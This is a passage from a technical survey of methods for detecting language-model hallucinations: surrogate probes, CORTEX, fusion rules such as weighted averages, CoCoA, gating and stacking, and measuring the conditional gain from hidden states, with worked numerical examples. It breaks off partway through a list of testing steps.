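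Singh and colleagues also tested the general version, trained on all five datasets, on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 12,948 claims and documents that they had kept out of training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of correct answers passed, was between 67.1% and 69.9%. MiniCheck-FT5, a model trained to check claims against documents, scored 75.0%. Part of the gap may be because they cut sources to 1,200 characters during training, while sources in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. They estimate that retraining with more data and sources of up to 2,000 characters would narrow the gap to between one and three percentage points, but they had not yet tested this.

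MiniCheck needs only the document and the claim, so it can be used without extracting attention weights. When a source document is available, it makes sense to try a checker of this kind before building a surrogate pipeline.

### Reading the same answer with and without the source

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, have the surrogate read each answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without them. A token that rests on the documents should change more between the two readings than an invented one. For token $i$, the detector subtracts one final-layer hidden state from the other:

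$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

Later parts of an answer may build on facts that earlier parts took from the documents. To allow for this, the detector computes how much of the token's change it can attribute to the tokens before it, and subtracts that part:

$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention token $i$ gives to earlier answer token $j$. For example, if each hidden state has a single entry, the third token's entry might change by 1.2. If that token gives attention of 0.5 and 0.3 to earlier tokens whose entries changed by 2.0 and 0.5, those tokens account for $0.5 \times 2.0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 1.15$ of the change, leaving 0.05. A small neural network takes $\Delta h_i$ and $c_i$ as input and assigns each token a risk score.

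The last step smooths the scores, because human annotators usually mark whole phrases. The detector recalculates the scores assuming that each token has a 99.3% chance of sharing its neighbour's label. Three tokens with raw scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 probably belong to one false phrase, so the middle score rises to 0.95. Smoothing can also hide a short error. If a single wrong digit scores 0.9 between two tokens that score 0.1, its score falls to 0.11.

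Furumai and colleagues trained the detector on 4,530 answers from the question-answering part of RAGTruth and tested it on another 900. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B as surrogates. On individual tokens, the detector's AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 for the best competing method, RAGLens. To score a whole answer, they took its highest token score after weaker smoothing, which gave an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91. RAGLens, which was trained on whole answers, did almost as well, at 0.88 to 0.90.

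The second reading most clearly helps locate errors within an answer. On HalluRAG, a second dataset with labels by GPT-4o, CORTEX again led on individual tokens, at 0.82 to 0.84. For whole answers it scored 0.85 to 0.87, the same range as the SAPLMA probe, which reads each answer once. The method also needs training data with the false words marked, which is scarce. It can't check answers that a model gives from memory, because without a source document it has nothing to compare.

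### Why results on RAGTruth disagree

Singh and colleagues' AUROC of up to 0.84 seems to contradict Hussain and Kantarcioglu's finding that almost every method performed near chance on the same corpus. The two studies used different training data, features and answers, any of which could explain the gap. Furumai and colleagues' experiments help separate these explanations because they include SAPLMA, which the two benchmarks in the previous section also tested on RAGTruth prompts.

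| Study | Detector | Who wrote the answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | SAPLMA | unclear | 0.46 |
| Li and colleagues | SAPLMA | the model being probed | 0.70–0.78 |
| Furumai and colleagues | SAPLMA | RAGTruth's six models | 0.81–0.89 |
| Furumai and colleagues | CORTEX | RAGTruth's six models | 0.89–0.91 |
| Singh and colleagues | 18 kinds of feature | RAGTruth's six models | 0.81–0.84 |

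Explicit attention features can't be the main reason for the difference, because SAPLMA doesn't use them and still reached 0.81 to 0.89 when Furumai and colleagues trained it on stored answers and human labels. The hidden states it takes as input reflect the source, because the surrogate processes the source before the answer.

More training data probably helped, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Singh and colleagues trained on 10,563 RAGTruth answers and Furumai and colleagues on 4,530. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu used as few as the 500 answers they took from HaluBench, their probes had far less training data. But in their own tests on TruthfulQA, SAPLMA came close to its best score with only 250 labelled answers. A shortage of data should also weaken the signal rather than remove it entirely.

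The answers are the most likely cause. In that study, Llama-3.3-70B either read RAGTruth's stored answers or wrote new ones that kept the old human labels (see the previous section). Furumai and colleagues had smaller surrogates read the stored answers, and the same kind of probe worked well. This makes it more likely that Llama-3.3-70B wrote new answers, or that answers and labels were mismatched in some other way.

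The higher scores pool answers from all six models, so a detector may gain from recognising each model's style. It could reach 0.72 just by knowing which model wrote each answer. CORTEX scores well above that, so it must detect more than style, but a wrapper around a single model would lose whatever help style provides. Singh and colleagues tried to rule out the influence of style by reporting an AUROC for each model. However, their processed data didn't record which model wrote each answer, so they used "synthetic groupings" of 377 answers each, and the figures labelled "GPT-4" and "Llama-2-7B" don't describe those models.

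A surrogate can detect many unfaithful answers in RAGTruth, but its accuracy on answers from a current model is unknown, because the most advanced generator in the corpus is GPT-4.

### What a wrapper offers

A wrapper's main attraction is that one system can score answers from every provider. A company that sends easy questions to one model and hard ones to another can use the same surrogate for both, and for answers it stored months ago. The surrogate's features don't depend on whether the provider returns token probabilities. Singh and colleagues' results with a half-billion-parameter model suggest that the surrogate can be small and cheap to run, at least for checking answers against a source.

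A developer can also replace parts of a wrapper without access to the generator. Replacing the surrogate takes some work, because a new model has a different number of layers and heads and the classifier must be retrained. The best layers also change. In Singh and colleagues' tests of attention to the source, for example, the most informative layer for summaries was 16% of the way through Llama-3-8B and 64% of the way through Llama-3-3B. But the developer can reuse the old labelled answers with the new surrogate.

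### What it costs

Resampling costs far more than running a small surrogate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of \$10 per million input tokens and \$50 per million output tokens. A request with a 2,000-token prompt and 500 tokens of output, including hidden reasoning, costs 4.5 cents, so ten resamples add 45 cents. Caching the repeated prompt reduces the 20 cents for input but not the 25 cents for output. Hard questions cost more because OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens, and a model can use tens of thousands of them. An answer with 10,000 reasoning tokens costs about 50 cents for the reasoning alone, so ten resamples add more than \$5.

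The extra answers may also do little to help detect hallucinations. On the seven datasets of Pawar and colleagues, standard semantic entropy with 10 or 20 answers per question had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4. Each dataset had at most 200 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but none is high. A developer could resample only when the surrogate scores an answer as doubtful, though this would miss errors that it scores as plausible.

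Gaps in the surrogate's knowledge matter most for questions without a source. A company usually pays for a proprietary model because it has more knowledge or ability than the open models the company could run itself. On the hardest questions, the surrogate is therefore less able to assess the claims than the model that wrote them. It may give a high risk score to a correct but obscure answer and a low one to a common misconception.

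Providers also change their models, and a detector tuned to one may not suit the next. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between 22 September and 9 November 2026. On 30 September, it gave customers two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A signal can disappear without notice. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had been getting token probabilities from two Gemini preview models until the same request returned an error.

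The less obvious danger is that a signal remains available but its meaning changes when the model does. Pawar and colleagues measured the von Neumann entropy of sampled answers to questions about financial texts. Its AUROC was 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.75 with GPT-5.4. The signal was more useful with the newer model, but a model change could also make a signal less useful. The surrogate's calculations stay fixed, but its classifier was trained to recognize the old model's errors.

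OpenAI's API used to return a fingerprint of the system behind each answer, which helped developers notice some changes to that system, but OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated. A developer can instead send a fixed set of questions at regular intervals, label the new answers as correct or incorrect, and check whether the detector's AUROC and false-positive rate have changed. The old labels can't be reused because a changed model will get different questions wrong.

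### If the provider runs the probe

A provider could avoid most of these problems by running a probe on its own model and returning only the score. The model already computes hidden states as it generates text, so the probe would add little computation, and its score would reflect the generator's own uncertainty. Customers would need neither a surrogate nor resamples, and the provider wouldn't have to reveal the model's weights or hidden states.

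OpenAI already runs at least two other checks on its models' output, neither of which estimates whether an answer is true. Its API can return moderation results with an answer if the developer asks for them, and could return a hallucination score the same way. The company also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment and raises alerts when necessary, according to its guide to the model.

Customers would have to trust a score they couldn't inspect. The provider would choose the training data, and a probe trained on trivia may fail on contracts or medical notes, as probes in published tests fail on unfamiliar tasks. A provider also has a commercial reason not to flag many of its own answers. Customers could check the score against labelled answers from their own work, but they couldn't retrain the probe if it did badly. Scores from different providers wouldn't share a scale, so a company using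 several models would need a separate threshold for each.

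## Combining the scores into one detector

A detector that computes several scores for an answer needs a rule to combine them. It can average them, multiply them, switch between them depending on whether the samples agree, or train a classifier on all of them. The choice matters most when every sample agrees but other signals point to an error, because some rules then give those signals no weight.

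### Averaging the scores

To compute a weighted average, the developer first converts each score to a confidence between 0 and 1, where a higher value means the answer is more likely to be right. The combined confidence is

$$c = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the confidence from signal $k$. The weights $w_k$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The detector flags any answer whose combined confidence falls below a threshold.

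Suppose a detector gives a weight of 0.5 to the normalised confidence from semantic entropy, 0.2 to the lowest token probability, and 0.3 to a probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The threshold is 0.6.

| Answer | Semantic entropy | Lowest token probability | Probe | Weighted average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.525 | flag |
| B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.585 | flag |
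| C | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.935 | pass |

Answer A resembles the birthplace example, in which ten samples split six, three and one. All ten samples agree for B and for C, so both get full confidence from semantic entropy. The detector still flags B because the other two signals are very low. It passes C even if C is wrong, because it cannot distinguish a consistent error with these scores from a correct answer.

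The detector only narrowly flags B. Unanimous agreement among the samples contributes 0.5 to the score, so the detector flags a unanimous answer only if the other two signals add less than 0.1. If the probe's confidence in B were 0.25 instead of 0.15, B would score 0.615 and pass. Without the probe, and with the other two weights rescaled to add up to 1, B would score 0.77.

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller introduced in 2023, is an early example of this rule. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe it as a weighted average of two parts. One part measures how well an answer matches other sampled answers, using exact matches and a model that detects contradictions. The other is the model's own judgement of its answer as incorrect, uncertain or correct, scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. Both parts are black-box signals, so BSDetector does not combine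 different levels of access to the model. The default ensemble in the uqlm toolkit follows BSDetector's design, according to Bouchard and colleagues, but users can choose their own weights or tune them on labelled answers.

Tuning means trying many sets of weights and keeping the one with the highest AUROC. With three signals and steps of 0.1, there are 66 sets to try. The developer should then measure the AUROC on other labelled answers, because the chosen weights may suit the tuning set by chance.

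A large weight doesn't guarantee that a signal has much influence. If the samples agree on 95% of questions, semantic entropy adds the same 0.5 to nearly every answer and can't change the order of those answers. Longer answers also tend to have a lower minimum token probability, so a minimum of 0.35 may be normal for a correct paragraph but worrying for a one-word answer. One solution is to replace each score with the share of labelled answers that were right at about that score. If 70% of answers with a minimum token probability near 0.35 were right, the confidence becomes 0.70.

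### Multiplying uncertainty by dissimilarity

CoCoA, which Roman Vashurin and six co-authors introduced in 2025, multiplies a token-probability score by a measure of disagreement. Pawar and colleagues give the formula as

$$U(y) = u(y) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - s(y, y_i)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the answer to score, $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the samples, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two answers. The uncertainty $u$ is the negative logarithm of the answer's sequence probability or, in a second version, of its length-normalised probability. CoCoA needs labels only to set an alarm threshold.

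If answer A is a single token with a probability of 0.35, $u$ is 1.05. Suppose six samples match A exactly and the other four have a similarity of 0.5 to it. The average dissimilarity is then 0.2, and A's risk score is 0.21.

The product rule avoids false alarms when a low token probability reflects only a choice of wording, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". The samples all mean the same thing, so the product stays small. With a weighted average, the low token probability would still raise the score.

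But the product rule misses B for the same reason. If B is a single token with a probability of 0.20, $u$ is 1.61. All the samples agree, so the dissimilarity is zero, which makes the product zero. C also scores zero, so no threshold can separate B from C.

The dissimilarity is rarely exactly zero, because paraphrases have slightly different embeddings. With an average similarity of 0.97, B would score 0.048, still less than a quarter of A's score. Such small differences can help rank answers. When Pawar and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten cheques, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 and CoCoA 0.77. Von Neumann entropy, which used only the embedding similarities, also reached 0.77. CoCoA's advantage there therefore probably came mostly from its finer measure of similarity and little from the token probabilities.

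### Switching when all samples agree

Pawar and colleagues propose a gate that uses semantic entropy only when it has something to measure. If the samples form $K$ groups, the risk score is

$$
\text{risk} =
\begin{cases}
\text{SE}, & K \geq 2 \\
\dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot f + b)}}, & K = 1
\end{cases}
$$

The second line is a logistic regression on a list of token features, $f$, summarised over all the samples. These features include the largest token entropy, the smallest gap between the two most likely tokens, and the variation in confidence across samples. The developer trains this classifier only on questions whose samples all fell into one group.

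Because the samples for B agree, the gate uses the token features instead of semantic entropy. The classifier might give B a risk of 0.80 and C a risk of 0.10.

The two branches score answers on different scales, and the published formula doesn't convert them to a common one. Semantic entropy is measured in nats and can reach 2.30 for ten samples, while the classifier returns a probability between 0 and 1. If the samples split nine to one, the entropy is 0.33, so the detector ranks that answer as safer than a unanimous one to which the classifier gives a risk of 0.40, whether or not it is less likely to be wrong. A developer could put the scores on a common scale by replacing each one with the error rate observed among labelled answers with similar scores from the same branch.

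The gate also depends heavily on correct grouping. If the grouping step wrongly puts one of B's ten paraphrases in a separate group, the gate switches to semantic entropy. B's risk then falls from 0.80 to 0.33, so an apparent disagreement among the samples makes the answer look safer.

### Training a classifier on every score

A stacked classifier takes all the scores as input for every answer and learns from labelled examples how to combine them. Pawar and colleagues join the semantic features, such as entropy and the number of groups, to the token features. They rescale each feature to the same spread, then use principal component analysis to replace the overlapping features with at most 15 combinations of them. A regularised logistic regression turns these combinations, $z$, into a risk, using the second line of the gate's formula with $z$ in place of $f$.

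For example, suppose we skip the compression step and training on the three confidences in the first table gives $w \cdot z + b = 3 - 2c_1 - c_2 - 4c_3$. The risks are then 0.36 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.04 for C. B is now the riskiest answer because the classifier gives the probe the largest weight.

The next table shows how the four rules score the same answers. Higher values mean more risk, but values can only be compared within a row.

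| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, subtracted from 1 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.065 |
| Product | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Stacked classifier | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

Logistic regression ranks answers by a weighted sum, so it works much like a weighted average. The main difference is that its weights can be negative, which helps when an uncertainty signal is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, as semantic entropy sometimes is when errors are consistent. But a weighted sum can't give token probabilities more influence when the samples agree, as the gate does. A developer can add this effect with a feature that equals the token uncertainty when all the samples fall into one group and zero otherwise. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, can learn such conditions from the data.

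C has the lowest risk, or ties for the lowest, under every rule. Combining scores helps only if at least one of them contains evidence of the error.

### How much a tuned ensemble gains

The two main groups of experiments on these rules combine scores from the text with token probabilities. Neither uses hidden states, so a gain in these tests doesn't show whether a model's internals are useful.

In a draft of their 2025 paper, Bouchard and Chauhan tested the tuned weighted average on six question sets, with 1,000 questions from each. Four models answered every question once and then 15 more times at temperature 1. The average could include scores based on agreement among the samples, token probabilities, and the verdicts of three language models acting as judges. Its AUROC was higher than the best single scorer's in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. Its F1, which combines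 the share of passed answers that are right with the share of right answers that pass, was higher in 16.

The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now several generations old. Bouchard and Chauhan give no count in the abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, writing only that the ensemble "typically surpasses its individual components".

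The comparison puts the ensemble at one disadvantage, because the best single scorer for each combination is picked after the results are known. A developer would have to choose a scorer in advance, and the best type varied. Among single scorers, black-box scorers did best in 11 combinations, judges in eight and token probabilities in five.

However, the result is weaker evidence for mixing access levels than it first appears. The team couldn't get token probabilities for GPT-3.5, yet the ensemble for that model won five of its six comparisons using only sampled answers and judges. Some of the gain may also come from GPT-4o, which was the best judge in 19 of 24 combinations. When GPT-4o judges a weaker model's answer, it may add knowledge that the weaker model lacks.

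Adding signals sometimes made the detector worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated its answers so reliably on AI2-ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, that the exact-match rate rounded to 1.00. Agreement among the samples was therefore almost useless for detecting hallucinations. Length-normalised token probability alone reached an AUROC of 0.93 and beat the tuned ensemble.

A later study from the same company, CVS Health, tests more ways of combining the scores. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* compares a weighted average, logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees (which add decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). It covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models on mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long answers. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than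 the best single scorer in 30 of 32 settings.

The gains were often small. On code, the best ensemble scored between 0.85 and 0.89, only 0.01 to 0.02 above the best single scorer. The study picks both the best scorer and the best of the four ensembles after seeing the test results. This favours both of them, so the count of 30 doesn't show how often a single ensemble chosen in advance would win.

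The choice of rule for combining the scores sometimes mattered more than the decision to combine them. On one set of mathematics questions, random forests reached 0.90 for both Gemini models, while weighted averages levelled off between about 0.80 and 0.86 across the models tested. On factual questions where one scorer was strong, a weighted average did about as well as the more flexible rules.

Which rule to use also depends on the amount of labelled data. The weighted average often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers, and logistic regression usually stopped after 200 to 300. Random forests and boosted trees kept improving with more data. The study recommends logistic regression as the best compromise between accuracy and stability. A developer with about 100 labels could start with a weighted average and switch to logistic regression as more labels arrive.

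The ensembles kept much of their advantage when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same field, such as two sets of mathematics questions. In 23 of 28 such tests, the transferred ensemble beat the best single scorer, and in 13 it did as well as one trained on the new dataset. The tests did not cover transfer to a different field, such as from mathematics to medicine.

Ensembles of black-box scores did nearly as well as ensembles of all the scores, which is the most useful result for a developer deciding which access levels to pay for. Combining several token-probability scores from a single answer helped only a little. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining different measures of the sampled text, and adding token probabilities to those measures made little difference.

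### When most errors come with unanimous samples

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY found token probabilities more useful, perhaps because their models repeated wrong answers more often. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples form one group. Among questions with hallucinated answers, the share where this happened ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial news.

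Some of these errors were detectable from token probabilities, which the team combined into a score called TopK. It adds the average top-k entropy over all the samples to the variance of their average log-probabilities. Among questions with unanimous samples, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But the share of hallucinated answers that scored below the median for correct ones ranged from 21% to 56% across datasets. That share would be about 50% for a score unrelated to errors, so TopK was useful on some datasets and worthless on others.

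The table gives the AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini. The results for the gate and the stacked classifier are from the versions that use semantic entropy corrected for meanings the samples may have missed. The CoCoA results are from the version without length normalisation.

| Dataset | Examples | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gate | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 200 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
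| AmbigQA | 198 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | 199 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD | 200 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Financial summaries | 171 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Questions on long documents | 30 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Across all four models, 26 combinations of model and dataset had enough right and wrong answers to calculate an AUROC. Stacking led or tied in 11 of them, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, the gate in three and semantic measures alone in one. Stacking's share is 42%, which the paper describes as "nearly half". The paper also counted the best of three versions of stacking but tested only one version of TopK, so stacking had more chances to win.

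A stronger argument for stacking is that its best version was within 0.05 AUROC of the leading method in 20 of the 26 combinations. On AmbigQA in the table, however, the stacked classifier scored 0.53, while CoCoA, which has no trained weights, scored 0.67. A classifier with many features and about 160 training examples in each round of cross-validation can easily learn patterns that don't hold for new answers.

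The datasets are too small to show which method is best. On the finance and law questions, the 95% confidence interval was 0.67 to 0.82 for the stacked classifier and 0.66 to 0.81 for TopK. On every dataset, the leading method's interval overlapped that of at least one competitor. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods perform equally, especially when both score the same answers, but a lead on one dataset here isn't enough reason to choose a method.

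The results also changed when the team generated new answers with the same model. In the second GPT-4.1-mini run, the stacked classifier's AUROC on the finance and law questions fell from 0.75 to 0.63. (Both figures pool predictions across the test rounds, so they differ slightly from the averages in the table.) On the financial summaries, TopK fell from 0.61 to 0.31, so correct summaries tended to look less certain than wrong ones. These changes are larger than many of the differences between the rules.

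The stacked classifier's success on SQuAD may come partly from answer length rather than uncertainty. SQuAD questions ask for short extracts from a passage, and length was the feature that best separated right from wrong answers. Pawar and colleagues warn that this may reflect the format of the task. They don't report results for a classifier using length alone, which would show how much the other features contribute.

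The inputs to a fused detector also affect each other, so a developer can't tune them separately. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 increased the average AUROC of the stacked classifiers from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA. Using three candidate tokens per position instead of one raised the average AUROC from 0.63 to 0.74 on the finance and law questions but made no difference on SQuAD. A developer whose API returns only one candidate can therefore lose much of the benefit.

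### Adding hidden states

Some detectors combine samples and internal features in one score. EigenScore, for example, measures how widely the hidden states of sampled answers spread. Semantic Energy (Ma et al., 2025) groups sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but also uses the model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities.

Converting logits to probabilities can discard information. With two candidate tokens, logits of 12 and 10 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 5 and 3, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. The size of the logits may still indicate how strongly the model supports the answer. A score based on logits can therefore differ between two unanimous answers that both have a semantic entropy of zero. As Pawar and colleagues note, the method requires white-box access, since APIs that report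 log-probabilities don't report logits.

A more flexible approach is to keep the scores separate and add a probe's output to any of the rules above, as in the example with answers A, B and C. The developer can then replace or drop the probe without redesigning the detector. If the model's weights are unavailable, the developer can use a probe on a surrogate model instead.

Putting the raw hidden state into the stacked classifier is riskier because principal component analysis could drop most of the information in the other scores. If every feature is scaled to the same variance, a hidden state with 4,000 entries would supply 99.9% of the total variance when combined with three other scores. Principal component analysis keeps the combinations of features with the most variance, so the 15 components it kept would probably contain almost nothing from those three scores. Reducing the hidden state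 to one probe score first avoids this problem.

The fusion rule should be trained on probe scores for answers that the probe was not trained on. With 4,000 weights and 500 labelled answers, a lightly regularised probe can perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones in its training data, even if its AUROC on new answers is only 0.75. A fusion rule trained on the probe's scores for those training answers would rely almost entirely on the probe.

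The developer can prevent this with cross-validation:

1. Divide the labelled answers into five parts, keeping all answers to the same question together.
2. Train a probe on four parts and use it to score the fifth.
3. Repeat until every answer has a score from a probe that didn't train on it.
4. Train the fusion rule on these scores together with the other signals.
5. Retrain the probe on all five parts for use in the final detector.
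6. Test the complete detector on labelled answers that played no part in the earlier steps.

This procedure gives the probe a fair weight for questions like those in the training data, but it can't protect against a change of topic. If the probe stops working on a new topic and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, B's weighted average rises from 0.585 to 0.69, and the detector no longer flags it. The fusion rule can't adjust for the probe's failure because its weights are fixed. A developer who expects new topics can test for this problem by keeping some topics out of training and evaluating the combined detector on them.

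## Testing whether internal features add anything

A probe that does well alone may add nothing to a detector whose other signals already reveal the same errors. The test is to build the best possible detector without hidden states, then add them and measure the change in performance.

### Why a probe's own AUROC is not enough

Suppose a test set has ten wrong answers and ten right ones. A detector that uses only the model's outputs flags eight of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.90 with ties counted as half. A probe that flags the same eight answers also scores 0.90, but adding it to the detector leaves the AUROC unchanged. A probe that flags only the two wrong answers the detector missed scores 0.60 alone, but adding it raises the AUROC to 1.

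Comparing a probe with one simple baseline also isn't enough to show that internal features add anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a small Qwen model would solve a programming task. The probe scored 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. It still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, so length explains little of its success, but the wording of the task might still explain much of it.

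Li, Ma and Wang define the quantity that matters, the conditional gain, as

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

The detector $S^*$ uses all the output-side information, meaning the prompt, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement among samples. $S^* + H$ adds hidden states to these inputs. Both detectors must use the same answers and the same split between training and test data.

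A model computes its hidden states from the prompt and the answer, so a powerful enough text classifier with enough examples could in theory make the same predictions as one that uses the hidden states. Conditional gain therefore depends on the classifiers and the amount of training data, and is not a fixed property of the model.

### Measuring the gain on two tasks

Li, Ma and Wang tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity, a field with standard catalogues that make answers easy to check. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as wrong if it contains a nonexistent identifier that wasn't copied from the prompt. A real identifier for the wrong technique counts as right, so this task tests only for invented identifiers. In the other task, the model answers a multiple-choice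 question.

Each model supplied about 8,700 recall answers, of which 4% to 8% were wrong, and about 1,750 multiple-choice answers, of which 18% to 19% were wrong. The team sorted the output-side information into five blocks:

| Block | Recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | identifiers in the answer | chosen letter |
| Surface form | length, layout, number of identifiers | option lengths, word overlap |
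| Text | full answer | text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling | token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated confidence | probabilities of the four letters, agreement among samples |
| Prompt | prompt text and task type | question and all options |

They trained a logistic regression on each block, then another that combined the five scores. For a second detector that included hidden states, they trained one more regression on the hidden state 70% of the way through the model and gave its score to the combining regression as a sixth input. They kept everything else the same between the two detectors. They used five-fold cross-validation, repeated three times, and kept all six answers to each recall prompt in the same fold.

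To get a confidence interval, they drew prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's answers together, until they had as many prompts as in the original data, then recalculated the gain. They did this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. Answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so drawing single answers as if they were independent would make the interval too narrow.

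| Model and task | Outputs only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |
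| Llama, multiple choice, full response in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) |

All the gains are positive, but the probes that did best alone added the least. The last row shows how an incomplete baseline can exaggerate the gain. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, while Llama explained its choice, typically in about 900 characters. The original baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the explanation. Adding the full response barely changed Qwen's gain but reduced Llama's by about a third, so that part of Llama's apparent benefit was already available from the text.

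### Why the gain on recall was so small

For Qwen, a classifier using only the identifiers in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.983. The same identifiers come up for many different prompts, so a classifier can learn from the training data which ones exist. The complete output-side baseline reached 0.989, so hidden states could add at most 0.011.

The gains on the tasks look much more alike as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. On recall, hidden states closed about 14% of that distance for both models. On multiple choice, with the full response in the baseline, they closed 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. The gain on recall may therefore be small mainly because the task was easy, rather than because the hidden states added little.

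The obvious check is to keep every identifier in either the training data or the test data, but not both. Li, Ma and Wang planned this test and had to abandon it, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99.2% of the answers into one group. They ran two substitutes:

- They divided the identifiers into five sets, tested on one set at a time, and relabelled each answer using only the identifiers in that set. The baseline fell to 0.81 and the gain rose to 0.0285, close to Qwen's gain on multiple choice. This fits the explanation above, although the relabelling changed the task as well as the split.
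- They kept only the invented identifiers from appearing on both sides of the split. The gain was 0.014, but the full detector no longer clearly beat a classifier that used identifiers alone.

Neither result shows how much hidden states would help with identifiers that the detector has never seen.

### How the baseline and the probe affect the gain

Removing the generation and sampling block on multiple choice lowered Qwen's baseline from 0.820 to 0.568. Adding hidden states then raised the score by 0.257, compared with 0.029 when the block was included. The final detector still scored lower without the block, at 0.825 instead of 0.849, so comparing the two detectors by gain alone would favor the worse one.

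On multiple choice in the same experiment, Qwen's hidden states alone scored 0.829, about the same as the generation and sampling block alone, at 0.826. This suggests that a developer who can't resample every answer could get similar accuracy from one pass with a probe, even though combining the two adds little.

That block also scored slightly higher than the complete baseline of 0.820. The other four blocks were close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.58, and including them seems to have added noise. Hidden states improve on the best single block by 0.023, compared with 0.029 over the complete baseline.

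The gain also depends on the type of probe. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, a neural network with SAPLMA's three-layer design gave a gain of only 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. A different form of regularised regression gave 0.025, and boosted trees gave 0.023. A developer who tried only the neural network might have concluded that hidden states were useless.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives another example of a gain that shrinks as the baseline improves. It studies models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times, and uses a probe to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model states it. Hidden states added 0.153 to a baseline of token log-probabilities, but the gain fell to about 0.05 once the baseline included prompt length and the depth of the proof the question required. Much of what the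 probe predicted could therefore also be predicted from features of the question. Under the study's own rules, which were fixed in advance, the result is unresolved.

Li, Ma and Wang's baseline could be stronger as well. It has no semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT score, and it represents text by counts of words and character sequences. A language model reading the answer would probably do better than these counts. A stronger baseline would probably reduce the gain further, though a better choice of layer might increase it. The results also come from two small models in a single field, on tasks with answer keys, so they may not carry over to larger models or to open-ended answers.

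### How to run the test

A developer with access to hidden states can run the same kind of test on their own system:

1. Collect answers from the model that the detector will monitor, using questions like those its users ask, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Build the strongest detector possible from outputs alone. Include simple features such as answer length and question type, and check that the combination does at least as well as its best single input.
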